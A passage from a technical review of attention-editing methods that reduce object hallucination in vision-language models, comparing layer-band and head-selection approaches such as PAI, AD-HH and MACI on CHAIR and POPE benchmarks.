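$$\mathrm{SVAR}_{5\text{–}18} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{\ell=5}^{18}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{VAR}^{(\ell,h)} .$$

Attention on the image, summed over the 14 layers, averaged 1.70 for real objects and 1.25 for false ones. That is an average of about 12% of each layer's attention for a real object and 9% for a false one.

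The paper gives a p-value of about $10^{-213}$ for this difference, but with over 6,000 tokens even a slight difference would be statistically significant. The detection score, AUROC, is more informative. It is the chance that a randomly chosen real object has a higher sum than a randomly chosen false one, and guessing would give 0.5. Here it was about 0.74, so in roughly one pair out of four the false object had more attention on the image than the real one.

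This table gives the average share per layer, calculated from the published sums, and the AUROC for each model:

| Model | Band | Real objects | False objects | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5–18 | 12.1% | 8.9% | 0.74 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 5–18 | 10.7% | 7.6% | 0.75 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 3–14 | 18.8% | 13.9% | 0.74 |
| Shikra | 3–13 | 53.3% | 49.4% | 0.68 |

Jiang and colleagues compared the attention sum with a baseline detector that applies the logit lens to every image token in every layer and takes the highest probability for the object's name. The attention sum did better by 6 to 9 points on both sizes of LLaVA and on MiniGPT-4. On Shikra it did no better than the baseline, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.70. Shikra puts about half its attention on the image whether the object is real or not, which Jiang and colleagues name as a limitation of their measure.

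They also trained a small neural network on the separate shares of every head. It reached an AUROC of 0.902 with the heads of layers 5 to 18, 0.896 with those of layers 0 to 4, and 0.903 with those of all 32 layers. The last two bands did somewhat worse, at 0.873 and 0.843. The separate shares hold much more information than their sum, but that information isn't specific to the middle band, since the five early layers were almost as useful as the fourteen middle ones.

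Part of the difference in attention between real and false objects may come from where a word appears in the caption, since *HaloProbe* (2026) found that image attention in the first ten layers falls as the text gets longer. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports equally strong attention for real and false objects in the mid-to-late layers.

### An edit that pools the heads

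When Jiang and colleagues mapped attention onto the pictures, they noticed that heads tended to attend to the same place when the model named a real object and to different places when it named one that wasn't in the picture. In a beach scene, the heads attended to the frisbee when the model wrote "frisbee", but to a tree, a person and a tent when it wrote "cars", though there were none. These are selected examples, and the paper doesn't measure how common the pattern is.

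Their edit tries to use this agreement. For image token $i$ and head $h$, with attention logit $S^{(h)}_i$, it is

$$S^{(h)}_i \;\leftarrow\; S^{(h)}_i + \alpha\,\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h'=1}^{H} \left|S^{(h')}_i\right| .$$

Unlike in PAI, a given image token gets the same boost in every head of a layer, in proportion to the average size of its logits.

Suppose a layer has three heads. A token showing a dog has a logit of 4 in each of them, while a token showing a wall has 6 in the first head and 0 in the others. Their average logits are 4 and 2, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ the dog's logit rises by 2 and the wall's by 1 in every head. In the first head, the wall's attention falls from 7.4 times the dog's to 2.7 times.

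Using the absolute value causes a problem here, as it does in PAI. If all three heads gave the dog a logit of −4, the average absolute value would still be 4 and the dog would get the same boost. The method therefore boosts a token as much when all the heads give it little attention as when they all give it a lot.

The edit also changes only the newest token's attention. Kaduri and colleagues found that the prompt tokens carry much of the image's content too. When the researchers cut the generated tokens off from the image but left the prompt tokens connected, InternVL2-76B could still describe the main objects. When they cut off the prompt tokens instead, it couldn't produce a meaningful description. If LLaVA works the same way, an edit to the newest token leaves an important route from image to caption unchanged.

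Jiang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 and to 0.55 for Shikra. They used the bands listed above, and no second run without the image. Each cell gives CHAIR_S and F1 under greedy decoding:

| Model | Unedited | PAI | Middle-band edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 53.0 / 76.7 | 24.2 / 75.2 | 25.0 / 76.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 49.8 / 78.2 | 33.0 / 77.8 | 25.8 / 77.3 |
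| Shikra | 57.6 / 75.3 | 38.6 / 76.2 | 23.8 / 72.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.8 / 71.1 | 23.2 / 71.4 | 21.4 / 70.8 |

These drops are large and well beyond sampling error. Compared with PAI, the edit is about equal on LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4 and clearly better on the other two, though it loses 3.5 points of F1 on Shikra. F1 holds steady on LLaVA, but the captions name fewer real objects as well as fewer false ones. On the 7B model, recall (estimated from F1 and CHAIR_I as before) falls from about 70% to 64%, and higher precision makes up for it.

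On AMBER, a separate test with 1,004 images, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that contained a hallucination fell from 35.4% to 20.2%. All three AMBER scores in the paper count errors, so they don't show how many real objects the captions lost.

Jiang and colleagues ran PAI's attention edit, without its output correction, in the same bands, which helps show how much of this is due to the choice of layers. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR_S was 26.6, close to the 25.0 from their own method. But on Shikra it was 45.8, against 23.8 for their method, and on MiniGPT-4 it was 30.2, hardly below the unedited model's 31.8. The right band was evidently not enough on those two models. The comparison doesn't settle which formula is better, because the paper doesn't mention tuning PAI's $\alpha$ for the narrower bands.

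### The same edit in four bands

The most direct evidence for the middle band is a test on LLaVA-1.5-7B in which Jiang and colleagues applied their edit to each of the four stages separately:

| Layers edited | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 53.0 | 15.6 | 76.7 |
| 0–4 | 31.0 | 10.4 | 77.1 |
| 5–18 | 25.0 | 6.7 | 76.1 |
| 19–26 | 53.4 | 14.3 | 77.5 |
| 27–31 | 53.4 | 15.7 | 77.2 |

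The clearest result is that the edit does nothing useful after layer 18. Jiang and colleagues write that editing the two later bands increased hallucination, but the increase of 0.4 points is two captions out of 500. The image attention share is also high in layers 19 to 26, where the edit fails, so a high share alone doesn't make a layer a good place to edit.

The lower boundary has much weaker support. Editing only layers 0 to 4 gives an improvement of 22 points, compared with 28 for layers 5 to 18, and it does so with five layers instead of fourteen and a slightly higher F1. The 6-point difference is only about as large as the margin of error for independent samples, but CHAIR_I also favours the middle band, so layers 5 to 18 are probably better at this setting. However, $\alpha = 0.5$ was chosen for the middle band, and a band with fewer layers might do better with a stronger edit.

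It is also odd that editing the early layers works at all. In the blocking experiments of *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, the models kept over 90% of their performance without image features in the first six layers. If image features matter so little in those layers, extra attention to the image there shouldn't prevent many errors by supplying better information. It might instead make the captions more cautious or change what later layers receive.

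Jiang and colleagues didn't try layers 0 to 18 together, or a band shifted by a few layers in either direction, so their test can't show that 5 and 18 are the best limits. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026), which uses a different edit, reports better results from editing layer 5 through the last layer than from editing layers 5 to 18.

### Choosing the band by eye

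Jiang and colleagues write that their two tools make it easy to find a suitable band for any other model, but they call finding the exact range "somewhat subjective" when they list limitations in the appendix.

In Shikra, the image attention share is very high in nearly every layer, so no band stands out. Jiang and colleagues added up the shares in each layer, fitted a seventh-order polynomial to the totals, and found a relatively high stretch in the middle of the curve. They used this stretch and the attention steps' contributions to the correct word to choose layers 3 to 13. For MiniGPT-4 they chose layers 3 to 14. They gave no threshold for either choice that would let another researcher arrive at the same numbers, and the four-band test covers only LLaVA-1.5-7B.

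The 13B version of LLaVA-1.5 has 40 layers, but Jiang and colleagues used the same band as in the 7B model, layers 5 to 18. That band ends about 59% of the way through the 7B decoder and about 48% of the way through the 13B decoder. If the stages keep their relative depth, the larger model's band should be roughly layers 6 to 23. The edit still halved CHAIR_S on the 13B model, so either the edit works with a misplaced band or the stages don't scale with depth. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a future method could learn a weight for each layer and locate the stages automatically.

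### What happens just above the chosen strength

The band also does not remove the need to tune $\alpha$. Each cell gives CHAIR_S and F1:

| $\alpha$ | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| unedited | 53.0 / 76.7 | 49.8 / 78.2 | 31.8 / 71.1 |
| 0.3 | 41.8 / 77.9 | 44.4 / 78.1 | 28.0 / 70.5 |
| 0.4 | 41.6 / 78.1 | 44.6 / 77.5 | 27.2 / 71.2 |
| 0.5 | 25.0 / 76.1 | 25.8 / 77.3 | 22.4 / 70.8 |
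| 0.6 | 1.0 / 49.3 | 6.4 / 57.7 | 20.6 / 69.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 / 36.8 | 2.4 / 40.0 | 14.6 / 67.4 |

At 0.6, only five of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 500 captions contain a false object, but the F1 of 49.3 and CHAIR_I of 0.9 imply a recall of about 33%, less than half that of the unedited model.

The two CHAIR scores also give a rough count of object mentions. False objects make up 0.9% of all mentions, so if each of the five faulty captions has one false object, the 500 captions together mention objects about 555 times, or roughly once each. The unedited captions must mention them at least 1,700 times. A typical caption at 0.6 therefore probably names one thing, such as the dog, and leaves out the sofa, the table and the person beside it. The scores don't show whether the caption stops after a short sentence, continues about colours and mood, or breaks down into nonsense.

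Even at the recommended 0.5, the edit can make captions less detailed and more repetitive. In one of the paper's examples, the unedited model describes a dog on a table, with two people and a chair in the room. The edited caption leaves out the table, the people and the chair, and uses the word "dog" five times in four sentences.

PAI's edit also broke down at 0.6 on LLaVA, so restricting the edit to the middle layers hasn't widened the usable range on that model. MiniGPT-4 has a much wider usable range, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to its smaller number of image tokens.

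### The case made again in 2026

In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Region-Aware Attention Recalibration*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) build on this work with a method called SADI. They worry that one head with extreme logits can distort the average that Jiang and colleagues use, so they take the median instead. For four heads with logits of 1, 1, 1 and 9, the average is 3 and the median is 1.

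SADI also makes the boost larger for image tokens on which the heads' logits differ. A head whose logit has the same size as the median gets no boost, and a head at least one standard deviation away gets the full boost. The direction of the difference doesn't matter, so the head with a logit of 9 would receive a boost while the three whose logits agree would not. This is hard to reconcile with the stated aim of suppressing outlying heads, though the boost is still larger for tokens with high logits in most heads.

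Xu and colleagues repeated the layer test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, with the same first two bands and a third covering layers 19 to 31. CHAIR_S fell from 53.0 to 20.4 with layers 5 to 18, to 24.6 with layers 0 to 4, and to 51.6 with layers 19 to 31. As Jiang and colleagues found, the late layers made little difference. The early layers again gave most of the improvement that the middle band did (28 points against 33), which is awkward for the view that the middle band is the right place, although here their F1 was a little lower (75.2 against 76.4). Because Xu and colleagues reused the earlier boundaries, their test also can't show that 5 and 18 are the best limits.

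The reported scores on the other models are also lower than Jiang and colleagues': 21.2 on LLaVA-1.5-13B, 20.0 on Shikra and 19.2 on MiniGPT-4. Xu and colleagues describe running the rival methods themselves, but all the rival scores in their main CHAIR comparison match Jiang and colleagues' exactly. If Xu and colleagues copied those scores and tested SADI on a different random set of 500 images, its lead of 2 to 5 points could be due to chance. On POPE, they report that SADI raised LLaVA-1.5's average F1 from 79.65% to 86.73%, but the LLaVA-1.5 paper reports an average of 85.9% for the unedited model.

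Xu and colleagues found that SADI's F1 also drops sharply above a certain strength, and they recommend settings "strictly at the edge of this cliff". They describe the method as robust over a broad range that makes tuning for each case unnecessary, but that kind of robustness is unlikely at settings so close to a sharp drop.

Their broadest claim is that the middle band is "universally consistent" across architectures and model sizes, moving to about layers 8 to 24 in 13B models. They give layer-by-layer results only for LLaVA-1.5-7B. They also tested LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra and MiniGPT-4, the same Vicuna-based set that Jiang and colleagues used. Even within this set, Jiang and colleagues place the 13B model's band differently, at layers 5 to 18, and both papers report that CHAIR_S fell by about half or more.

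## The view that layers and heads must be measured in each model

Jiang, Chen and colleagues set the limits of their middle band using curves and a logit lens. Other researchers think no fixed band is safe, so they run a causal test on the model they want to correct. They switch off or replace one part at a time, record how the probability of a false word changes, and edit only the parts with the largest effect. The part is usually a single head rather than a layer, so the test can distinguish heads in the same layer that have opposite effects.

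### Switching off one head at a time

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Modular Attribution*, did this with LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model described 1,500 images from COCO's training set, and the researchers used COCO's labels to sort the objects it named into real and false. They then set the output of one component $c$ to zero, gave the model the same image and the same caption up to the false word, and compared that word's probability with its probability in the intact model. The component's influence is the average drop over all $m$ false words:

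$$I_c = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{false words } y}\left[P(y) - P_{\text{without } c}(y)\right] .$$

They first tested whole modules, which were the attention step of each layer and the feed-forward network that follows it. Removing an attention step lowered the probability of false words about 3.5 times as much, on average, as removing a feed-forward network, so they then tested all 1,024 heads.

A head can strongly influence false words just because it contributes to every word. Yang and colleagues therefore subtract the head's influence on real objects from its influence on false ones. Suppose that removing a head lowers the probability of the false object "handbag" from 0.400 to 0.392 and that of the real object "dog" from 0.900 to 0.899. The head's score is 0.008 − 0.001 = 0.007. If both probabilities had fallen by 0.008, the score would be 0.

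When the researchers chose the 20 heads to edit by their influence on false words alone, CHAIR_S fell from 51.8 to 41.8. When they chose the 20 heads that scored highest after the subtraction, it fell to 29.6.

Individual scores are small, though, and the scale on the published map of heads ends at 0.01, or one percentage point of probability. The test also removes only one head at a time, so if two heads have the same function, removing either may change little and both may get a low score. The caption up to the false word stays fixed, so the test doesn't measure any effect a head had on the earlier words.

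### Where the heads lie

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the heads with the highest scores are mostly in the middle and deeper layers. The heads with the lowest scores, which support real objects more than false ones, are mostly there too. This is probably the best argument for choosing heads rather than layers, since any band of layers wide enough to cover the highest-scoring heads would also cover many of the lowest-scoring ones. In MiniGPT-4, the highest-scoring heads are in the latter half of the decoder.

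These positions fit poorly with the band of layers 5 to 18, above which extra attention to the image did not help LLaVA. Both results can be right because the edits differ. A late layer may be a poor place to add image information but a good place to stop a head from copying associations from the text.

The 20 highest-scoring heads in LLaVA put 4.75 times as much attention on text (the user's prompt and the caption so far) as on the image, compared with 1.35 times for the 20 lowest-scoring heads. Yang and colleagues think the highest-scoring heads inherited this bias toward text from Vicuna, the language model on which LLaVA is built. They gave Vicuna the same text without the image and compared the two models' attention patterns. The similarity was 0.84 for the top-scoring head and 0.63 for the bottom-scoring head, where 1 means identical patterns. When they repeated LLaVA's training on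 images, the attention of the top three heads also changed more slowly than that of the bottom three.

A head's attention to text isn't enough to show that the head is harmful. Head 4 in layer 31 of LLaVA also relies on text, but removing it has no particular effect on hallucinated objects. Yang and colleagues suggest that such heads keep the language fluent. A researcher who picked heads from attention statistics alone would switch off some of these too.

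Position in the caption may be a confound here too, because the subtraction doesn't match false words with real ones by position. Some heads may score highly because they matter more late in a caption, where false objects tend to appear.

### Damping the worst heads

Yang and colleagues then tried two edits on the heads they had found. Multiplying the attention weights on text by a factor below 1 reduced the rate of false objects, and the same edit had much less effect on random heads. Multiplying the weights on the image by up to 3.5 had no useful effect.

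The second result does not necessarily contradict PAI, which works by raising attention to the image, because the boost was mild compared with PAI's. Multiplying a weight by 3.5 and rescaling is the same as adding 1.25 to the logit. PAI with $\alpha = 0.5$ adds more than that to every image logit whose absolute value exceeds 2.5, in all heads of 30 layers.

Setting the text weights to zero throughout a caption made the writing worse. The finished method, AD-HH (adaptive deactivation of hallucination heads), therefore checks each selected head at every step. If the head's total attention to text exceeds a threshold, the method sets those weights to zero for that step. Otherwise it leaves the head unchanged. Yang and colleagues use 20 heads and a threshold of 0.4 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and 10 heads and a threshold of 0.5 for MiniGPT-4. At the 0.4 threshold, a head with 0.60 of its attention on text,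 0.15 on the image and 0.25 on the system prompt would have its text weights set to zero, while a head with 0.35 on text would not be changed.

These are the CHAIR_S scores with greedy decoding and, for the first two models at least, captions of at most 128 tokens:

| Model | Unedited | AD-HH |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.8 | 29.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 (built on Llama 2) | 40.6 | 35.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 48.6 | 38.8 |
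| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 28.4 | 22.6 |
| Chameleon-30B | 38.0 | 34.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 23.2 | 20.4 |

The method works best by far on the model Yang and colleagues developed it for. The drops on MiniGPT-4, Chameleon and LLaVA-1.6 are within the margin of error for independent samples.

The main comparison doesn't report recall or F1, so it doesn't show how many real objects the captions left out after the edit. Three people graded LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions on a scale that went up to 5. After the edit, the score for accuracy rose from 3.25 to 3.87, and the score for writing quality fell slightly, from 3.99 to 3.85.

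Yang and colleagues also counted the heads that scored at least a quarter of the highest score in the model. They found 42 in the 7B version of LLaVA, 37 in the 13B and 10 in the 34B. They take this to suggest that larger models with more training have fewer hallucination heads. However, the cut-off depends on the highest score, so one head with an unusually high score would lower the count even if the others were no better.

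### The ranking depends on the question

AD-HH uses captions to identify the attention heads it edits. In *Intervene-All-Paths* (Qian, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), it reduced hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions almost as much as in the original AD-HH paper, lowering CHAIR_S from 52.2 to 33.2, but it had no effect on POPE's yes-or-no questions. Accuracy on POPE's adversarial split was 80.9% with and without AD-HH.

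Qian and colleagues explain this by the routes information takes through the model. The image can influence the answer directly, when the newest token attends to image tokens, or indirectly, when the prompt tokens attend to the image and the newest token attends to the prompt. They blocked each route in turn in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Blocking the direct route lowered accuracy on POPE by only 1 to 2 points but more than doubled CHAIR_I in captions, from 14.6 to 32.4. Blocking the route through the prompt lowered accuracy on POPE to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. The same pattern appeared in Qwen-VL-Chat, a 2023 model with a different language model.

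This helps explain why PAI improved LLaVA much less on POPE than on captions. PAI edits only the newest token's attention, so it strengthens a route that POPE answers hardly depend on.

To cover both routes, Qian and colleagues give every head two scores. The text-to-text score measures how far the head's output favours the right word over a wrong one. If $x$ is the vector that enters a layer and $o_h$ is the output of head $h$, the head's effect on a word $w$ is

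$$\log P(w \mid x + o_h) - \log P(w \mid x) ,$$

where the model's output layer turns both vectors directly into probabilities. The score is the average effect on correct words minus the average effect on wrong ones. The image-to-text score uses the first mention of each object in the prompt or the answer. For objects that are present, it takes the head's attention on the part of the picture that shows them, and from this it subtracts the head's attention on the whole image for objects that are absent.

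One run of the model per example gives both scores for every head, which takes far less compute than switching heads off one by one, but it isn't an equivalent test. The text-to-text score applies the output layer to middle layers, as the logit lens does, so it has the same weakness in early layers. It also leaves out whatever later layers do with a head's output.

Qian and colleagues compared the text-to-text rankings from different kinds of question. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the ranking from POPE's adversarial split correlated at 0.82 with the ranking from the random split and at 0.84 with one from yes-or-no questions about different images. When they turned the same task into multiple choice ("Which of the following appears in the image?"), the correlation fell to 0.12. For Qwen-VL-Chat, the correlation was 0.05 with multiple choice and −0.01 with captions.

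So a list of heads found with one kind of question may be useless for another, even in the same model. But the low correlations may simply reflect the different answer formats. In a yes-or-no test, a head scores well if it favours the correct word, while in multiple choice the answer is probably a letter. Heads that handle letters would then appear only in the multiple-choice ranking. Qian and colleagues themselves conclude that the text-to-text heads mainly help the model follow the answer format.

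Their edit scales the output of whole heads rather than changing attention weights. It switches off the worst text-to-text heads by multiplying their output by 0, and it doubles the output of the heads that are best on both scores. For short answers on LLaVA, it switches off 20 heads and doubles up to 30. For captions, it switches off 40 and doubles up to 90.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unedited | PAI | AD-HH | Intervene-All-Paths |
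|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR_S | 52.2 | 28.8 | 33.2 | 26.6 |
| POPE, adversarial (accuracy) | 80.9 | 82.5 | 80.9 | 82.8 |
| Multiple choice, adversarial (accuracy) | 64.4 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 69.7 |

The lead over PAI is 11 captions out of 500 and less than a point on POPE. AD-HH improves multiple-choice results by almost 4 points, presumably using heads found on captions. If so, the heads transfer better than one would expect from the low correlations.

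The POPE gains also start from a weak baseline. Qian and colleagues sampled answers at random from the model's probabilities instead of taking the most likely one, and the unedited model's F1 was 83.7%, 82.4% and 80.0% on the three splits. The edit raised it to 86.0%, 84.9% and 82.1%, which is still below the scores LLaVA's developers reported without any edit. Part of the gain may come from correcting errors that random sampling introduced.

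Results on Qwen-VL-Chat give a better argument for choosing heads with care. PAI lowered CHAIR_S from 43.4 to 17.2, but the average caption shrank from 98 to 37 words or tokens and F1 fell from 76.4 to 70.1. Intervene-All-Paths lowered CHAIR_S only to 34.2, but its captions were nearly as long as the originals and F1 was 77.2. Qian and colleagues still had to adapt the measurement by hand for this model. Its heads spread some attention over most of the image, so the original image-to-text score would have favoured heads with little attention on the image. They therefore dropped the subtraction from the score.

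### Scores for whole layers

In *Locate-then-Sparsify*, Dang, Bi and colleagues (2026) use a similar test to decide how strongly to edit each layer. They switch off the layer's heads one at a time, measure how much each removal lowers the log-probability of a false word, and add up the results. For a caption, they score every word of a sentence that contains a false object, giving more weight to the false object, words late in the sentence, and cues such as "additional", which often introduce invented details.

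The edit is activation steering, which changes a layer's internal state and leaves the attention weights alone. Dang and colleagues take two existing steering methods, Nullu and VTI, and skip every layer that scores less than half the average. The remaining layers get a strength of

$$\lambda_\ell = \lambda\,(1 + \tilde{s}_\ell) ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the usual strength and $\tilde{s}_\ell$ is the layer's share of the total score. This scales the edit less than one might expect. If 20 layers remain, the average share is 0.05, so an average layer gets 1.05 times the usual strength and a layer with twice the average score gets 1.10 times. Nearly all of the benefit must therefore come from the layers that the method leaves out.

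LLaVA-1.5-7B had a CHAIR_S score of 53.0 without an edit. Choosing layers improved Nullu's score on this model from 50.2 to 46.8 and VTI's from 47.4 to 35.8, though VTI's captions also became about 8% shorter. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 2025 model that scored 27.0 without an edit, choosing layers improved Nullu's score from 27.4 to 23.8 and VTI's from 25.5 to 24.8. Only VTI's improvement on LLaVA is clearly larger than sampling error.

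Akl, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *HIME*, score layers without a causal test. They compare the attention in each layer when the model reads a true caption and a false one, and permanently change the feed-forward weights most in layers where the attention is similar for both. They still chose the range of layers to edit separately for each model. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR_S was 18.6 when they edited layers 5 to 32 and 13.8 when they edited layers 20 to 32. They also describe the middle layers as more robust to hallucination in one passage and more susceptible in another, so it is unclear how the score relates to depth.

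### Heads that follow a false premise

The methods described so far look for heads that make a model invent objects. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies a related failure, in which the user's question assumes something false about the picture and the model answers as if it were true. For example, if the picture shows a cat and the user asks what colour the dog's collar is, the model may answer "red".

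The researchers ran each model on the same image with a misleading question and with a neutral one. Then they repeated the misleading run, replacing one head's output with its output from the neutral run. If this made the false answer less likely relative to the true one, the head had been contributing to the error, and if it made the false answer more likely, the head had been counteracting it. Replacing a head's output disrupts the model less than setting it to zero, because the rest of the model still receives the kind of input it normally gets.

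They ranked the heads on 256 examples in each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Both kinds of head were concentrated in the middle and deep layers, as in Yang and colleagues' results. The driving effects added up to about 1.5 times the resisting effects and were spread over more heads. The top five heads of each kind accounted for 27% of the resisting effect and 14% of the driving effect.

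Jiang, Wu and colleagues had used only questions that named a wrong object. They then switched off the driving heads and tested the models on questions with a wrong attribute, questions with a wrong relation between objects, and a second benchmark, SCI, where the text has a substituted object. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that followed the false premise, before and after:

| Model | Object | Attribute | Relation | SCI |
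|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8 → 22.5 | 55.4 → 48.4 | 56.9 → 47.4 | 64.0 → 48.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5 → 25.9 | 55.7 → 44.3 | 58.8 → 55.5 | 44.6 → 39.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4 → 22.4 | 65.4 → 33.0 | 67.7 → 47.7 | 94.8 → 76.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0 → 42.9 | 84.9 → 59.1 | 80.3 → 62.3 | 94.0 → 75.6 |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4 → 66.1 | 94.3 → 77.4 | 92.5 → 79.5 | 99.2 → 95.0 |

All 20 rates fell, which is good evidence that the heads do more than react to one kind of question. The drops range from 3 to 32 points and don't follow a simple pattern. In Qwen3-VL, the heads found using wrong objects reduced wrong attributes (11 points) more than wrong objects (5 points) or wrong relations (3 points). The percentages are consistent with a test of about 370 relation questions, so the 3-point drop is only about 12 answers.

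In most columns, the gains are smaller on the two Qwen models than on the others, possibly because the Qwen models had fewer errors to remove, at least on wrong objects. Switching off the same number of random heads left the error rate on wrong objects nearly unchanged in all five models. Many papers on attention editing leave out this control.

This transfer is between kinds of question within one model. Jiang, Wu and colleagues ranked the heads separately in each of the five models, and the transfer does not establish whether those rankings overlap between models.

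Switching off the driving heads can also harm answers to ordinary questions. The researchers therefore trained a small detector on the outputs of the resisting heads and switched off the driving heads only when it detected a conflict. This method, called MACI, barely changed accuracy on neutral questions in the Qwen models (from 78.2% to 77.7% in Qwen2.5-VL), but lowered it from 73.5% to 68.8% in InternVL3 and from 63.4% to 56.9% in LLaVA-7B. In those two models, either the detector reports conflicts too often or the driving heads also help answer ordinary questions.

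### Text-only models

Researchers measured heads in this way for text before most of the work on images. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, which lets a user mark the important part of a prompt. In selected heads, the method multiplies the attention weights on everything else by a small number and rescales the row. The researchers chose these heads by steering one head at a time on a sample of examples from each of several tasks, ranking the heads by the resulting accuracy and keeping those near the top for more than one task. This helps exclude heads that work for only one format, a problem that Qian and colleagues later found in LLaVA. PASTA is meant to make a model follow marked instructions and facts, and any reduction in false statements is at most a by-product.

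*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) studies hallucination in answers that a model bases on retrieved documents. It traces errors to attention heads that fail to carry information from the documents into the answer, and to feed-forward networks that add too much of what the model learned in training. Its remedy strengthens those heads and weakens those networks. Yang and colleagues found that feed-forward networks mattered much less than attention for false objects in LLaVA, so identifying the components responsible for errors in image captions may not be a good guide to errors in text.

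### What a search costs, and what it fits

Each of the four vision-language methods that run a search needs labelled examples, and each still leaves some settings for the researcher to choose:

| Method | Labelled data for the search | Settings still chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|
| AD-HH | 1,500 images | number of heads, text threshold |
| Intervene-All-Paths | a new set for each answer format (500 images for captions), with object locations | number of heads per score, two multipliers |
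| Locate-then-Sparsify | 200 examples | cut-off for layers, steering strength |
| MACI | 256 pairs of questions, plus examples to train the detector | number of heads |

Labels are easy to get for COCO's 80 object types. For medical scans or engineering drawings, someone would have to write them.

The amount of computing depends on the test. AD-HH needs at least one run for every caption and head, or about 1.5 million runs for 1,500 captions and 1,024 heads. Yang and colleagues found that 500 images gave nearly the same ranking of heads as 1,000 (a correlation of 0.93), and using 500 would cut this to about half a million runs. But that correlation covers all the heads, and the edit uses only the top 20, whose order could be less stable. Dang and colleagues' search needs much less computing and takes one to two hours on a single GPU for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Both tests are run only once per model,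 and the edits then add little or no time per answer.

A more serious problem is that the search may choose heads that suit its examples rather than the model. Yang and colleagues took the heads they had found using COCO and tested them on Nocaps, a set of images with objects that COCO lacks. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR_S fell by about 8 points (from 43.2 to 35.6), compared with 22 on COCO. On MiniGPT-4, it fell by 11 points, compared with 5 on COCO. The heads carry over to new images to some extent, but the size of the gain on COCO doesn't predict the gain elsewhere.

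Dang and colleagues' own check is less encouraging. For captions of COCO images by LLaVA-1.5-7B, these are the scores when the layer choice came from different examples:

| Source of the layer scores | CHAIR_S |
|---|---|
| none (Nullu in all layers) | 50.2 |
| Antidote, a set of questions with false premises | 49.8 |
| GQA, a set of questions about other images | 49.5 |
| the usual mix, including COCO captions | 46.8 |

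When the layer scores came from another dataset, editing only the chosen layers was hardly better than editing all of them. Dang and colleagues still conclude that their gains don't come from overfitting, and their results on yes-or-no questions support this. Accuracy on GQA was 77.3% with layer scores from either COCO or Antidote, and 77.2% with the usual mix.

The difference may arise because GQA and Antidote supply short answers, while the test used long captions. Dang and colleagues separately scored the layers with only their short examples and got a CHAIR_S of 50.0, against 47.3 with only the long ones. If the form of the answer matters more than the images, as Qian and colleagues' correlations also suggest, someone who wants better captions needs labelled captions from the model in question. They would have to repeat the search if the model also answers multiple-choice questions.

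## The view that the edit should adapt to each token

The searches behind AD-HH and MACI each produce one list of heads, and the edit uses that list for every word. Other researchers think the right place to edit differs from word to word, because some words, such as "motorcycle", depend on the picture and others, such as "the", do not. To avoid a fixed list, some have used signals from the model's calculations to determine when and where to edit, while others have looked for an edit that works in any layer or in all of them. If either approach worked fully, a method could move to a new model without a new search.

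### Editing only when the prediction is uncertain

The first approach is clearest in the work of Lei, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *See Only When Needed*. Their method, Context-aware Attention Intervention, relies on entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H = -\sum_w p(w)\,\log p(w) .$$

Entropy is 0 when one word has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads across more words. The researchers used the logit lens to get word probabilities after each layer. In one caption, the entropy in the deeper layers was much higher for "traffic light", which wasn't in the picture, than for "man", which was. Entropy was low for words such as "the" and "at".

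At each step, the method first compares the newest token's vector at layer 0 with every image token. It passes each cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1, through a sigmoid function to get a relevance weight $w_j$. Then, in each layer from a chosen start layer onwards, it checks the entropy after the previous layer. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, the method changes the logits of the image tokens:

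$$A_j \;\leftarrow\; A_j + |A_j|\,w_j .$$

This is PAI's formula with $w_j$ in place of $\alpha$. An optional last step subtracts a run without the image, also as in PAI.

One of the paper's examples comes from MME, a test of yes-or-no questions. LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered yes to "Is there only one zipper in the picture?" The researchers set the start layer to 26 and the threshold to 0.2. The entropy exceeded 0.2 after layers 26, 27, 29 and 30, so the method edited layers 27, 28, 30 and 31, and the answer changed to no. The threshold is quite low, since an entropy of 0.2 would correspond to probabilities of about 95% and 5% if only two answers were possible.

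The method is more selective about when to edit attention than about which image tokens to emphasize. A sigmoid turns similarities between −1 and 1 into weights between 0.27 and 0.73, so an image token with a similarity of 0 still gets a weight of 0.50, the same as PAI's $\alpha$ for LLaVA. The newest token is also the word just written, not the next one. If the caption so far is "next to a", the token's vector at layer 0 mostly represents "a", which is little help in finding the motorcycle.

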